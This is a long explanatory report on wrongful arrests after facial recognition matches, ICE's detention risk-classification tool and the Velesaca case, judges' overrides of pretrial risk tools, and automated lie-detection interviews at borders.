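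Even a perfect match would have established only whose picture was on the fake card. The chief himself pointed out, in remarks quoted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, that the person using such a card may not be the person pictured.

The Fargo detective appears to have compared the suspect with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs, and a judge signed a warrant on 1 July. West Fargo had the same lead but charged nobody because it lacked enough evidence. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that Fargo's officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Bank records her lawyer later produced showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Lipps says in her lawsuit that her face, build and tattoos also differed from those of the woman on camera, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months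 after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

Reports differ on how long she was in custody. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* gives four, five and six months in a single article. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), officers arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July 2025, the jail in Fargo booked her in on 30 October, and she left it on 24 December. She therefore spent 163 days in custody, a little over five months, with 108 days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. The face match may not account for all of that time, because Gulf News cites court records indicating that part of her time in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

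Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, a week after her lawyer produced evidence of an alibi. The chief says his department did not learn she was in custody until 5 December, although by then she had been in the local jail for 36 days. Her lawyers say they have seen an email, sent the day she was arrested, notifying various North Dakota law enforcement staff of the arrest.

The charges were dropped, but prosecutors may bring them again if new evidence appears. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Both deny breaking the law and say investigators did not rely on the match alone. But the city acknowledges that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

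### When one match looks like several pieces of evidence

Kimberlee Williams became a suspect through a face search shared by email. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the impersonator to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told Montgomery County police that the name came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how.

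The other two counties received even less information. The investigator told them that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. Detectives there would have taken this for another police force's conclusion, though it came from the same anonymous search. They compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike.

Yu and Wessler, whose organisation represents Williams, say that none of the detectives checked whether a woman who lived in Oklahoma could have been in Maryland. Her location-tagged social media posts would have placed her at home. Police did not investigate the name on a fraudulent cheque, which had no connection to the bank accounts. The ACLU says they also concealed the face search from the court when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail in two states before prosecutors dropped the last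 of the charges.

The evidence against Robert Dillon looked stronger because two witnesses had identified him. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child in November 2023. The local sheriff's office ran a surveillance image through its facial recognition system, which returned a 93% match with Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. Both witnesses then picked his photograph from a group of similar ones, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Police arrested him in August 2024, but prosecutors filed no charges.

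The sheriff said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a face match alone as grounds for arrest. Police pointed to the two witnesses as further evidence. But the software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man on camera, and a resemblance that strong could easily have misled both witnesses. Yu and Wessler say police appear not to have checked whether Dillon could have been in the area at the time. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reported that he was suing several agencies by June 2026.

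### Evidence that officers could see

A face search doesn't account for height, weight or tattoos, so the people who check the match have to compare these themselves. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver, who has full tattoo sleeves that the suspect lacked, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler cite all three arrests as cases where police ignored visible differences.

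Officers can also explain away contrary evidence. In September 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that an accomplice at the state licensing department might have supplied it. A detective later watched footage of the banned man, saw that he and Killinger were different people and found no evidence of a conspiracy. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

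On 8 January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. They held him for almost ten hours. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He told Wilding and Booth that the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard, lighter skin and a bigger nose.

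Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match. But those officers compared the same two faces as the software, and they already knew its result. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. If so, a simple comparison could have prevented his arrest.

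His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They have now taken another, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. The software does now have a second image of him that it could wrongly match to a suspect.

#### Error rates by group

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had reported on the police algorithm in December 2025. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a candidate when the person is not in the database. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, a note from the barristers' chambers acting for Choudhury, gives these results:

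| Group | False positive rate | False candidates per 1,000 searches for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

These rates apply at certain settings of the software, so multiplying them by Britain's 25,000 monthly searches would not give the true number of false candidates. A stricter setting would return fewer false candidates but miss more culprits. The laboratory also measured only the software's output. Examiners would have to reject far more false candidates for some groups than for others to keep such large differences from leading to unequal numbers of arrests.

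Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee English and Welsh forces, responded that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but that this was "more by luck than design". Police arrested Choudhury the following month. A single case is not enough to determine whether the software's bias caused the arrest. The Home Office says it is developing a new national system with a better, independently tested algorithm.

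### A check in the street

An agent using Mobile Fortify, ICE's phone app, can complete the whole procedure in one encounter, with no separate examiner, witness or judge. The picture may well be clearer than a still from a bank camera, and the person is there to answer questions or show a document. But the app is meant for people the agent cannot identify, so the agent may have little else to check the match against.

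Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how people use a system's advice when they have only a few seconds to look. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The advice made them more accurate overall, most of all when they had seen the faces only briefly, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone.

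When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones, no matter how long they had seen the faces. So some participants had judged a pair correctly without help and then changed their answer. An earlier, easier version of the experiment showed a similar pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant, so haste may matter less when the faces are easy to tell apart.

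These were volunteers looking at photographs on a screen, but an agent in the street can ask for more information. The extra information helps only if the agent will believe it over the match. Reno police arrested Killinger even though he had a valid licence.

### The case for searching, and the missing error rate

Police have good reasons to use face recognition to look for a name, but they still have to test that name before they arrest anyone. The software can produce a name when police have no other leads. No officer could look through 19 million photographs, and the best software now compares clear images far more accurately than the average person. Investigations without it also go wrong, because witnesses can pick the wrong person from a line-up. Police leaders say their guidance already treats a match as a lead to investigate. West Fargo's handling of Lipps partly supports them, because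 its officers had the same match as Fargo's and charged nobody.

Nobody can say how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest, because no complete total exists for either searches or wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler list 14 publicly known cases in the United States. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group that works on police accountability, puts the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. Both counts are minimums, since a person may never learn that police used face recognition.

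Dividing the number of known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would be misleading, because a search that produces no suspect cannot lead to one. British police alone run about 300,000 searches a year. A more useful figure would be the share of face-match arrests that turned out to be mistaken. To calculate it, police forces would have to record every arrest that began with a face search and what happened to the case.

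### Evidence that does not depend on the face

A rule that a match is only a lead has not been enough. According to Lipps's lawsuit, West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both have policies against relying on a match alone, and Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council says forces should treat matches as intelligence, not fact. Such rules let officers decide what counts as confirmation. A detective can look at the photographs again, or show them to a witness, and honestly believe the lead now has support.

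Detroit's rule is more specific and bars police from requesting an arrest warrant when all they have is a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. The city agreed to the change in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams for $300,000. Its police had wrongly arrested him in January 2020 after a false match. Indiana has a similar protection in state law.

The evidence should come from somewhere other than the suspect's appearance. Bank records, phone records or an employer may show where the person was. Fingerprints or DNA may connect someone to the scene. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for results that would have pointed to another man. In the invented example, 30 of 100 innocent lookalikes passed two fully dependent checks. If police then checked where those 30 had been and cleared nine in ten, three would remain.

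Ideally, police would gather this evidence before a line-up, because a witness who has picked out a lookalike may become sure of the choice, and detectives may then read whatever they find next as confirmation. Some checks take time or need a court order, and some culprits leave no trace except a face on camera. Police would have to leave a few of those cases unsolved. Other checks take little effort, such as looking at the evidence of work meetings that Choudhury offered.

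Fargo's reforms deal mostly with the search. The department has stopped using West Fargo's results and will work with a state centre whose staff are trained in face recognition. A commander will see all identifications, but only once a month, so an arrest could easily come first. Better-run searches should prevent mix-ups like the one over the photographs in Lipps's case, but they will still return lookalikes.

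Courts may force police to find more evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a false match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as ruling out arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case is at an early stage. Fargo's defence that its investigators also used other methods suggests future disputes will be about what counts as corroboration.

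It is unclear how well Detroit's officers follow their rule. Yu and Wessler, whose organisation represented Robert Williams, give no figures on compliance. They list three arrests by Detroit police, the latest in February 2023, and none since the settlement. That is encouraging, but such cases can take years to become public. For example, Yu and Wessler published Kimberlee Williams's story almost five years after her arrest.

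## Accepting or overriding a recommendation to detain

Once police or immigration officers know whom they have arrested, someone has to decide whether to detain or release the person while the case goes on. A risk tool can forecast what the person will do, but no existing record can confirm the forecast. If an officer releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake becomes visible, but detaining a harmless person is a mistake that stays hidden because nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

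US immigration officers almost never overrode a system's recommendation to detain someone, but judges in US criminal courts often go against the recommendations they receive.

### From a score to a decision

Most risk tools award points for facts such as a person's age, pending charges and criminal history. The total corresponds to a probability that the person will reoffend or miss a court date. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American tool for defendants awaiting trial, uses just nine factors.

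Someone must choose the cut-off between low and high risk. Whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high" depends on how many harmless people one is willing to lock up to prevent a crime, which statistics cannot determine. Another rule turns the risk level into a recommendation, such as detaining everyone at high risk. An agency can change the cut-off or this rule without changing the tool's forecast, and the official using the tool may notice only that it now recommends detention more often.

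Researchers usually test a tool by pairing a person who went on to offend with one who did not, and measuring how often the tool gave the offender the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found results between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools. The tools therefore do better than guessing, but they fail to rank at least a quarter of such pairs correctly. A reviewer who can identify the errors has many to correct.

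### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

American law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain convictions or a final removal order. For many others, ICE can choose to detain them, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. The regulations require officers to decide each of these cases individually, according to whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond.

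ICE launched the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013 to help decide whether to detain someone. It applied fixed scoring rules and was not a trained model. The Obama administration hoped it would limit detention to people who posed a serious risk. Koulish and Evans describe how it worked in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (2020).

An officer first interviewed the person and recorded any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, pregnancy or past torture. The tool then checked whether the law required detention. If not, it used criminal records to score the person's danger to the public, taking into account how serious, numerous and recent the offences were. It scored flight risk from facts such as family ties, a stable address, permission to work and having a lawyer. The tool converted each score to a low, medium or high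 rating, and the two ratings together determined the recommendation.

The original tool could recommend release, detention with a bond of a stated amount, or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. It would normally recommend release for someone with two low ratings. The officer had to agree or disagree, and to give reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then read the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision. ICE had to complete this process within 48 hours of the arrest. A detainee could ask an immigration judge to reconsider the decision, but that could take weeks or months.

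Two people reviewed every recommendation before it took effect, which in principle was a stronger check than most of those in earlier sections. But ICE controlled the scoring and kept it secret. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to obtain the algorithm and publish its method, and concluded that political preferences drove it. Some minor charges carried so many points that release was nearly impossible, even without a conviction. ICE also changed the flight-risk score over time, so that community ties counted for less and the date of entry or an expired visa counted for more.

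### How officers' objections changed the tool

Many ICE officers thought the tool too lenient. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) measured how often officers objected to the tool's assessment in 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of it. With the version used around the 2012 presidential election, officers objected in 32.6% of cases that the tool rated a low danger to the public and 17.8% of those it rated a high danger. With the version used in 2015 and 2016, those figures were 20.3% and 1.7%.

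By 2016, officers were about twelve times as likely to object when the tool rated someone a low danger as when it rated someone a high danger. Koulish and Calvo call this a punitive bias. Not every objection in a low-danger case was a demand for detention, though, because a person rated a low danger could still be rated a high flight risk.

Objections became rarer partly because officers got used to the tool. The administration also added, removed and reweighted items specifically to reduce the number of objections, so some of the increase in agreement came from ICE changing the tool to match officers' decisions.

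Politics also seems to have affected officers' decisions. Their objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the algorithm stayed the same. Their union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday 26 September. Officers objected to 26% of low-danger ratings over a 44-day period, but to 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Two days are weak evidence, since there were only about 115 such ratings a day on average. But the endorsement seems to have no bearing on how dangerous a particular detainee is.

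ICE had already begun to narrow the tool's options under Obama. In February 2015 it stopped the tool from recommending bond, which left release, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor.

### The end of the "release" recommendation

On 5 June 2017 ICE also removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security later said the change was meant to align the tool with an executive order by President Trump, according to the ABA Journal. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing arrested migrants until their hearings. Officers could still legally release people, but the software no longer recommended it.

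Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions shortly before and shortly after that date. The people ICE arrested in early June were presumably much like those it arrested in late May. If releases fell suddenly on the day of the change, the change is the most likely cause, because a gradual shift in who was being arrested would have changed releases gradually. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity in time, cannot rule out the effect of another order that took effect on the same day.

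Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Before the change, officers rejected the tool's advice to release well over half the time but almost never rejected its advice to detain. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers overrode that advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

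Removing a tool's release recommendations can halve the number of releases, even if officers mostly ignored them. An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 of 1,000 people and detaining the other 900. Officers accept 40 of the release recommendations and override 1% of the detention ones, so they free 49 people. If the tool then recommends detention for all 1,000 and officers still override 1%, they free only 10. That leaves 39 more people in custody, although officers are as willing as before to override a recommendation to detain.

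The actual fall was smaller, partly because some cases went to supervisors without a recommendation. ICE cut those referrals by two-thirds at the same time and changed the flight-risk scores. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. He also could not tell whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others, because ICE's data left out demographic details.

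He describes the episode as a policy change that ICE carried out through software. People could have challenged or leaked a written order to detain twice as many borderline cases. The software change could take effect without officers having any opinion about detention policy, as long as they kept treating the tool's advice as they usually did.

### The New York office and the Velesaca lawsuit

In New York, releases almost disappeared. The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's records through a freedom of information request and, with the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued in February 2020 on behalf of Jose Velesaca and others. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed the records for the plaintiffs. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, set out his figures:

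| Decision by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release, all cases | 16% | under 2% |
| Bond, all cases | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Release, people at low risk of both flight and danger | 40% | 3% |
| Bond, people at low risk of both | 7% | 1% |
| Detention without bond, people at low risk of both | 53% | 96% |

These are averages over several years, so unlike Hausman's later study, they do not isolate the effect of the June change. Releases in New York, including those on bond, had been falling before that change, from around 40% of arrests in 2013 and 2014. Even so, the tool rated 322 people as low risk on both counts in the second period, and ICE detained 310 of them without bond.

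ICE denied that it had a "no-release policy". A senior official in the New York office swore that officers considered each person's circumstances. He pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 financial year had a conviction or a pending criminal charge. He added that more released migrants nationwide were failing to attend their hearings. ICE's lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool.

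Judge Hellerstein rejected this defence. ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested became markedly more criminal in 2017, and the evidence suggested that it was arresting more people without a criminal record. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". In March 2020 he barred the New York office from treating people more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017. This was a preliminary ruling, made before any trial, that the plaintiffs would probably succeed.

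The plaintiffs soon returned to court, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency refused to stop using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. In a March 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in every case, train its officers and have them document their assessment of each person, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). ICE still maintained that it had never had a no-release policy, Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports.

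Very little changed. From March 2022 to February 2025 the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4%, City Limits reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds in the last 14 months of that period, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In August 2025 Judge Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply with the settlement and to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan for doing so. He also extended the monitoring by a day for each day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

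Most of those three years fell under President Biden, who had promised a more humane approach to immigration enforcement. The tool also stayed in use nationally after the administration that removed its release option left office. The Department of Homeland Security kept it when it shut down several other AI programmes by the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*.

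### Judges who go against the advice

The evidence from criminal courts is much less alarming. In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, judges saw the PSA's recommendations in some of the 1,891 cases and decided the others without them. When judges saw the recommendations, they followed them 70% of the time. But the tool made little difference to how often they were too strict with people who would not have reoffended or too lenient with those who did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held across gender and race.

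A judge and a tool looking at the same criminal record will often agree anyway, so the 70% figure does not measure how often the PSA changed a decision. Some harmful deference could also have occurred without changing the error rate, if judges followed bad advice in some cases and good advice in others and the two effects cancelled out. The trial was large enough that a dramatic effect in either direction is unlikely.

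The judges may also have been right to override the PSA as often as they did. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the trial, found that always following the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than judges deciding without it. In particular, judges would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

Other studies found that judges often override advice, but not always wisely. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges tended to depart from its advice in favour of people who were married or had a job. When they departed from it for Black offenders, they tended to give longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over the years, though one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to the tool.

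Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges seem to have noticed useful facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report. The judges who did worse were significantly more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court. The sample is small, but the findings are a reason to let reviewers override a tool and to find out which reviewers do it well.

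Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk tools, and that the tools have had at most modest effects on their decisions. That is a fair summary of the trial and the studies of overrides, but these cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Hausman, however, cites research by Albright, who found that changes to an algorithm's recommendations led to large changes in judges' bail decisions.

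#### Which advice reviewers reject

The contrast between judges and immigration officers becomes sharper, and narrower, when one separates lenient advice from strict advice. Hausman gives these override rates:

| Reviewers | Share of lenient advice they rejected | Share of strict advice they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers before June 2017 | well over half | almost none |
| Virginia judges sentencing offenders | 57% | 27% |
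| Judges in another study of criminal courts | 12% | over half |

The Virginia judges rejected recommendations for leniency about as often as ICE officers did, but they also rejected more than a quarter of the recommendations against diversion. Hausman knew of no setting other than ICE in which reviewers virtually never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain.

### What could explain the difference

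ICE officers followed the tool when it recommended detention but usually rejected it when it recommended release. Automation bias alone cannot explain this, because someone who simply trusts the tool should accept both kinds of recommendation. The officers deferred selectively, to advice that matched what they or their superiors already wanted.

Laboratory studies of risk scores also find less deference than the term suggests. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's advice, and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Green and Chen found that people who received such advice predicted more accurately than a control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm, so they must have rejected some good advice. The advice also had different effects on how they treated Black and white high-risk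 defendants. In the previous section's face-matching experiments, by contrast, a wrong label or answer did make people more likely to err. People may defer less to risk scores because predicting whether someone will reoffend leaves more room for personal opinion than comparing two photographs.

Laboratory participants have no boss and face no consequences if a released defendant commits a crime. ICE officers have both to worry about.

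#### Independence from superiors

Hausman suggests that officers followed detention advice so closely because they lack the independence of judges, who can disagree with a risk tool without its owner's approval. An ICE officer answers to the supervisor who reviews the decision, and after June 2017 supervisors became more likely to reverse releases. An officer who expects a release to be reversed has little reason to propose it.

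But the same officers had resisted their political leaders for years. They objected to low ratings from a tool that the Obama administration had introduced to restrain them, and some joined a lawsuit against that administration's immigration policies. So they did not simply obey whoever was in charge in Washington. The attitude of immediate supervisors and colleagues may have mattered more, and in New York it seems to have survived two changes of president. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) argues that the agency's punitive culture defeated reform from above, and that who applies a rule may matter more than how it is written.

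#### Blame for a wrong release

If a released person commits a serious crime, the officer who approved the release may have to explain the decision to a supervisor, a reporter or a grieving family. Officers are unlikely to have to explain why they detained a harmless person. Koulish and Calvo found that officers objected more often to ratings of low danger than to ratings of low flight risk. This is consistent with officers trying to avoid blame, because a released person who disappears causes less outrage than one who hurts somebody.

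Judges face the same kind of blame, yet in one of the studies above they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Fear of blame may push every reviewer towards detention, but something else must determine how much it affects their decisions. Judges hold secure positions, which let them risk blame, and they have a duty to give the defendant a hearing.

Which error attracts blame depends on the tool's purpose. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official who accepts a score that is too high may keep someone in prison unnecessarily. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again. If an officer accepts a score that is too low, she may go without the protection she needs. The cautious override with VioGén is therefore to raise the score, and a police force that worries only about officers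 overreacting to the tool would miss the more dangerous mistake of accepting a score that is too low.

#### The default and the effort of rejecting it

When ICE removed the release recommendation, it changed the outcome a busy officer would reach by default. Hausman found that releases immediately fell by about half, which is good evidence that this default matters. It probably matters most in borderline cases, where an officer has no strong view and will accept either recommendation.

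Rejecting a recommendation also takes more work than accepting it. ICE officers had to enter reasons only when they disagreed with the tool, and the same is reportedly true of caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC. A reviewer with a long queue may not have time to write even a short explanation.

Extra paperwork can change what officers do. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo of what happened when the New York City police began requiring more documentation for street stops. Officers stopped fewer people, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. The requirement apparently discouraged the stops that officers found hardest to justify. Requiring written reasons only for release would probably discourage releases in the same way.

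At ICE, though, officers had to write reasons for rejecting either kind of recommendation. They did so for more than half of the recommendations to release people, so the effort cannot explain why they almost never rejected recommendations to detain. Workload does not clearly explain this either. In Koulish and Calvo's analysis, a larger caseload was associated with a weaker punitive bias in the 2012 version of the tool and a stronger one in the 2016 version.

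The 2022 settlement in New York required officers to document their assessment of every person, which should have made detention as much work as release. The release rate stayed at around 1%. This was a poor test of equal paperwork, since the judge found that ICE was not complying with the settlement. But it does suggest that requiring a form will not change much in an office that has already decided to detain people.

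Hausman's study shows that the recommendation itself can change decisions. The New York record suggests that superiors and office culture can keep people in detention even after a court has ordered a genuine review. An agency that wanted its officers to consider release would probably need to restore the release option, ask officers to give reasons for detention as well as for release, and stop supervisors from routinely reversing releases. None of these studies tested all three changes together.

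### Reading an override rate

Agencies sometimes cite overrides as proof that humans make the decisions. In the Velesaca case, ICE pointed out that its New York staff had been overriding the tool's recommendations more often. Judge Hellerstein replied that this did not explain why detention had risen sharply. An office could reject every recommendation to release and still present its high override rate as evidence of independent judgement.

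A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. In the invented example above, officers at first rejected 60 of the 100 recommendations to release and 9 of the 900 to detain, an override rate of 6.9%. After the tool stopped recommending release, they rejected 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The rate fell because the tool had stopped making the recommendations they rejected most often, not because they had become lazy or had learned to trust it. The real decline in objections between 2012 and 2016 is similarly hard to interpret because ICE kept editing the tool to suit its staff.

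Even within one kind of advice, the rate does not reveal whether reviewers overrode the right cases. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 people, 20 of whom would cause no trouble if released. Four reviewers might deal with them as follows (again, the figures are invented):

| Reviewer | Override rate | Harmless people released | Risky people released | Harmless people still detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
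| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides 10 cases at random | 10% | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Overrides 10 cases after reading the files closely | 10% | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 50% | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Two reviewers each override 10% of the recommendations, but one does far more good than the other. The reviewer who overrides 50% frees one more harmless person than the careful reviewer does, but also releases 39 more people who are a risk. If the tool had made no mistakes, the reviewer who accepted every recommendation would have been the best of the four.

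An override rate near zero is still a reason to investigate when the tool is known to make many mistakes. Pretrial tools misrank at least a quarter of the pairs in the tests above, so a reviewer who examines thousands of cases and never finds a wrong recommendation to detain is probably not checking for errors. Outsiders could learn little from the rate unless the agency published it separately for each kind of recommendation, along with reviewers' reasons and any changes to the tool.

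Later decisions by someone independent can also help. The Velesaca plaintiffs said that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of people at full bond hearings. Not all of those grants mean that ICE was wrong to detain the person, because the judges may have had evidence that the arresting officer lacked, and detainees had had time to find a lawyer. But a 40% release rate at the hearing is hard to reconcile with a rate of under 2% at the first decision, and people waited in jail for weeks or months between the two decisions.

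## Machine-led interviews and machine-written records

A statement is harder to check than a face match, which a detective can test by finding out where the suspect was that day. The interview itself produced the statement, and a supervisor who was not in the room has only the record. That record can reproduce an answer accurately without showing what led the person to give it.

Software can shape that record by scoring answers as truthful or deceptive, by asking the questions, or by writing the report afterwards.

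### Scoring travellers for deception

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a system for screening travellers that included automatic lie detection. Before the journey, a traveller would log on to a website, upload a picture of their passport and answer questions from an avatar of a uniformed border guard. Minkin and Brandner argue in *Borderline decisions?* that the lie detection lacked justification. EU law now regulates automatic lie detection tools.

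The detector is a trained model that watches the traveller's face through a webcam. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain that it tracks small movements, such as an eye going from open to half closed. It summarises 38 measurements for each second of video and gives that second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive), then averages the scores over the whole answer. It classifies the answer as truthful if the average is −0.05 or below and deceptive if it is +0.05 or above, and leaves anything in between unclassified. No single movement indicates a lie, so an officer can see which answer received a high score but not why it did.

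The researchers tested the detector on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless holiday items and told the truth. The other 17 received a false identity and a forbidden item, such as soap powder meant to represent drugs, and lied. Each volunteer answered 13 questions from a still picture of a guard, while a hidden operator decided when to play the next question.

The model was almost 97% accurate when its training data included other moments from the same person's interview. At a border, it would be used on people who weren't in its training data, so a second test is more relevant. The researchers trained the model on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one honest and one lying. Over nine such pairs, it was 76% accurate for the honest people and 74% for the liars, but accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. With so few people and such a wide spread, the true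 accuracy could be much higher or lower. The researchers also set the cut-off scores by hand using data from this experiment, which may have made the model look more accurate than it is.

Even 75% accuracy would be far too low for mass screening. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is lying about something important. Among 100,000 travellers, the system would flag 75 of the 100 liars along with 24,975 honest people, so about 0.3% of its flags would be right. Officers would need more than 8,000 hours to check all the flags at 20 minutes each. A journalist's trial of the system also produced a false positive, according to the title of Statewatch's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. The Intercept (2019) reported that researchers who sought the project's documents received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out.

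The planned final version would have changed the avatar's attitude after each answer, depending on the deception score. If an early score was too high, the change in attitude might unsettle an honest traveller and raise the later scores too. A supervisor who saw only the total would not know that this had happened.

#### The AVATAR kiosk

In 2011 and 2012, researchers led by the University of Arizona installed an interviewing kiosk called AVATAR in an office in Nogales, Arizona, where people apply for faster border crossings. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, reports on 258 interviews with applicants who volunteered. This version of AVATAR measured only the voice, while others also track eyes and posture. It flagged an answer if the applicant's voice differed sharply from their normal speech.

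The kiosk flagged 34% of answers as suspicious in the first test and 39% in the second. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21. The applicants had already passed checks against criminal and terrorist databases, and officers normally rejected few people at interview, so most of the flags were presumably false alarms. Nunamaker and colleagues did not measure how many flags were correct, because they were testing whether the kiosk could work in a real office.

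The kiosk also misheard applicants. Observers saw many cases in which an applicant said yes and the kiosk recorded no, or the reverse, and it sometimes registered background noise as an answer. One woman realised that she should have answered a question differently but had no way to go back. One question was whether the applicant had ever used illegal drugs, so an officer who read only the list of answers could have taken a misheard word for an admission.

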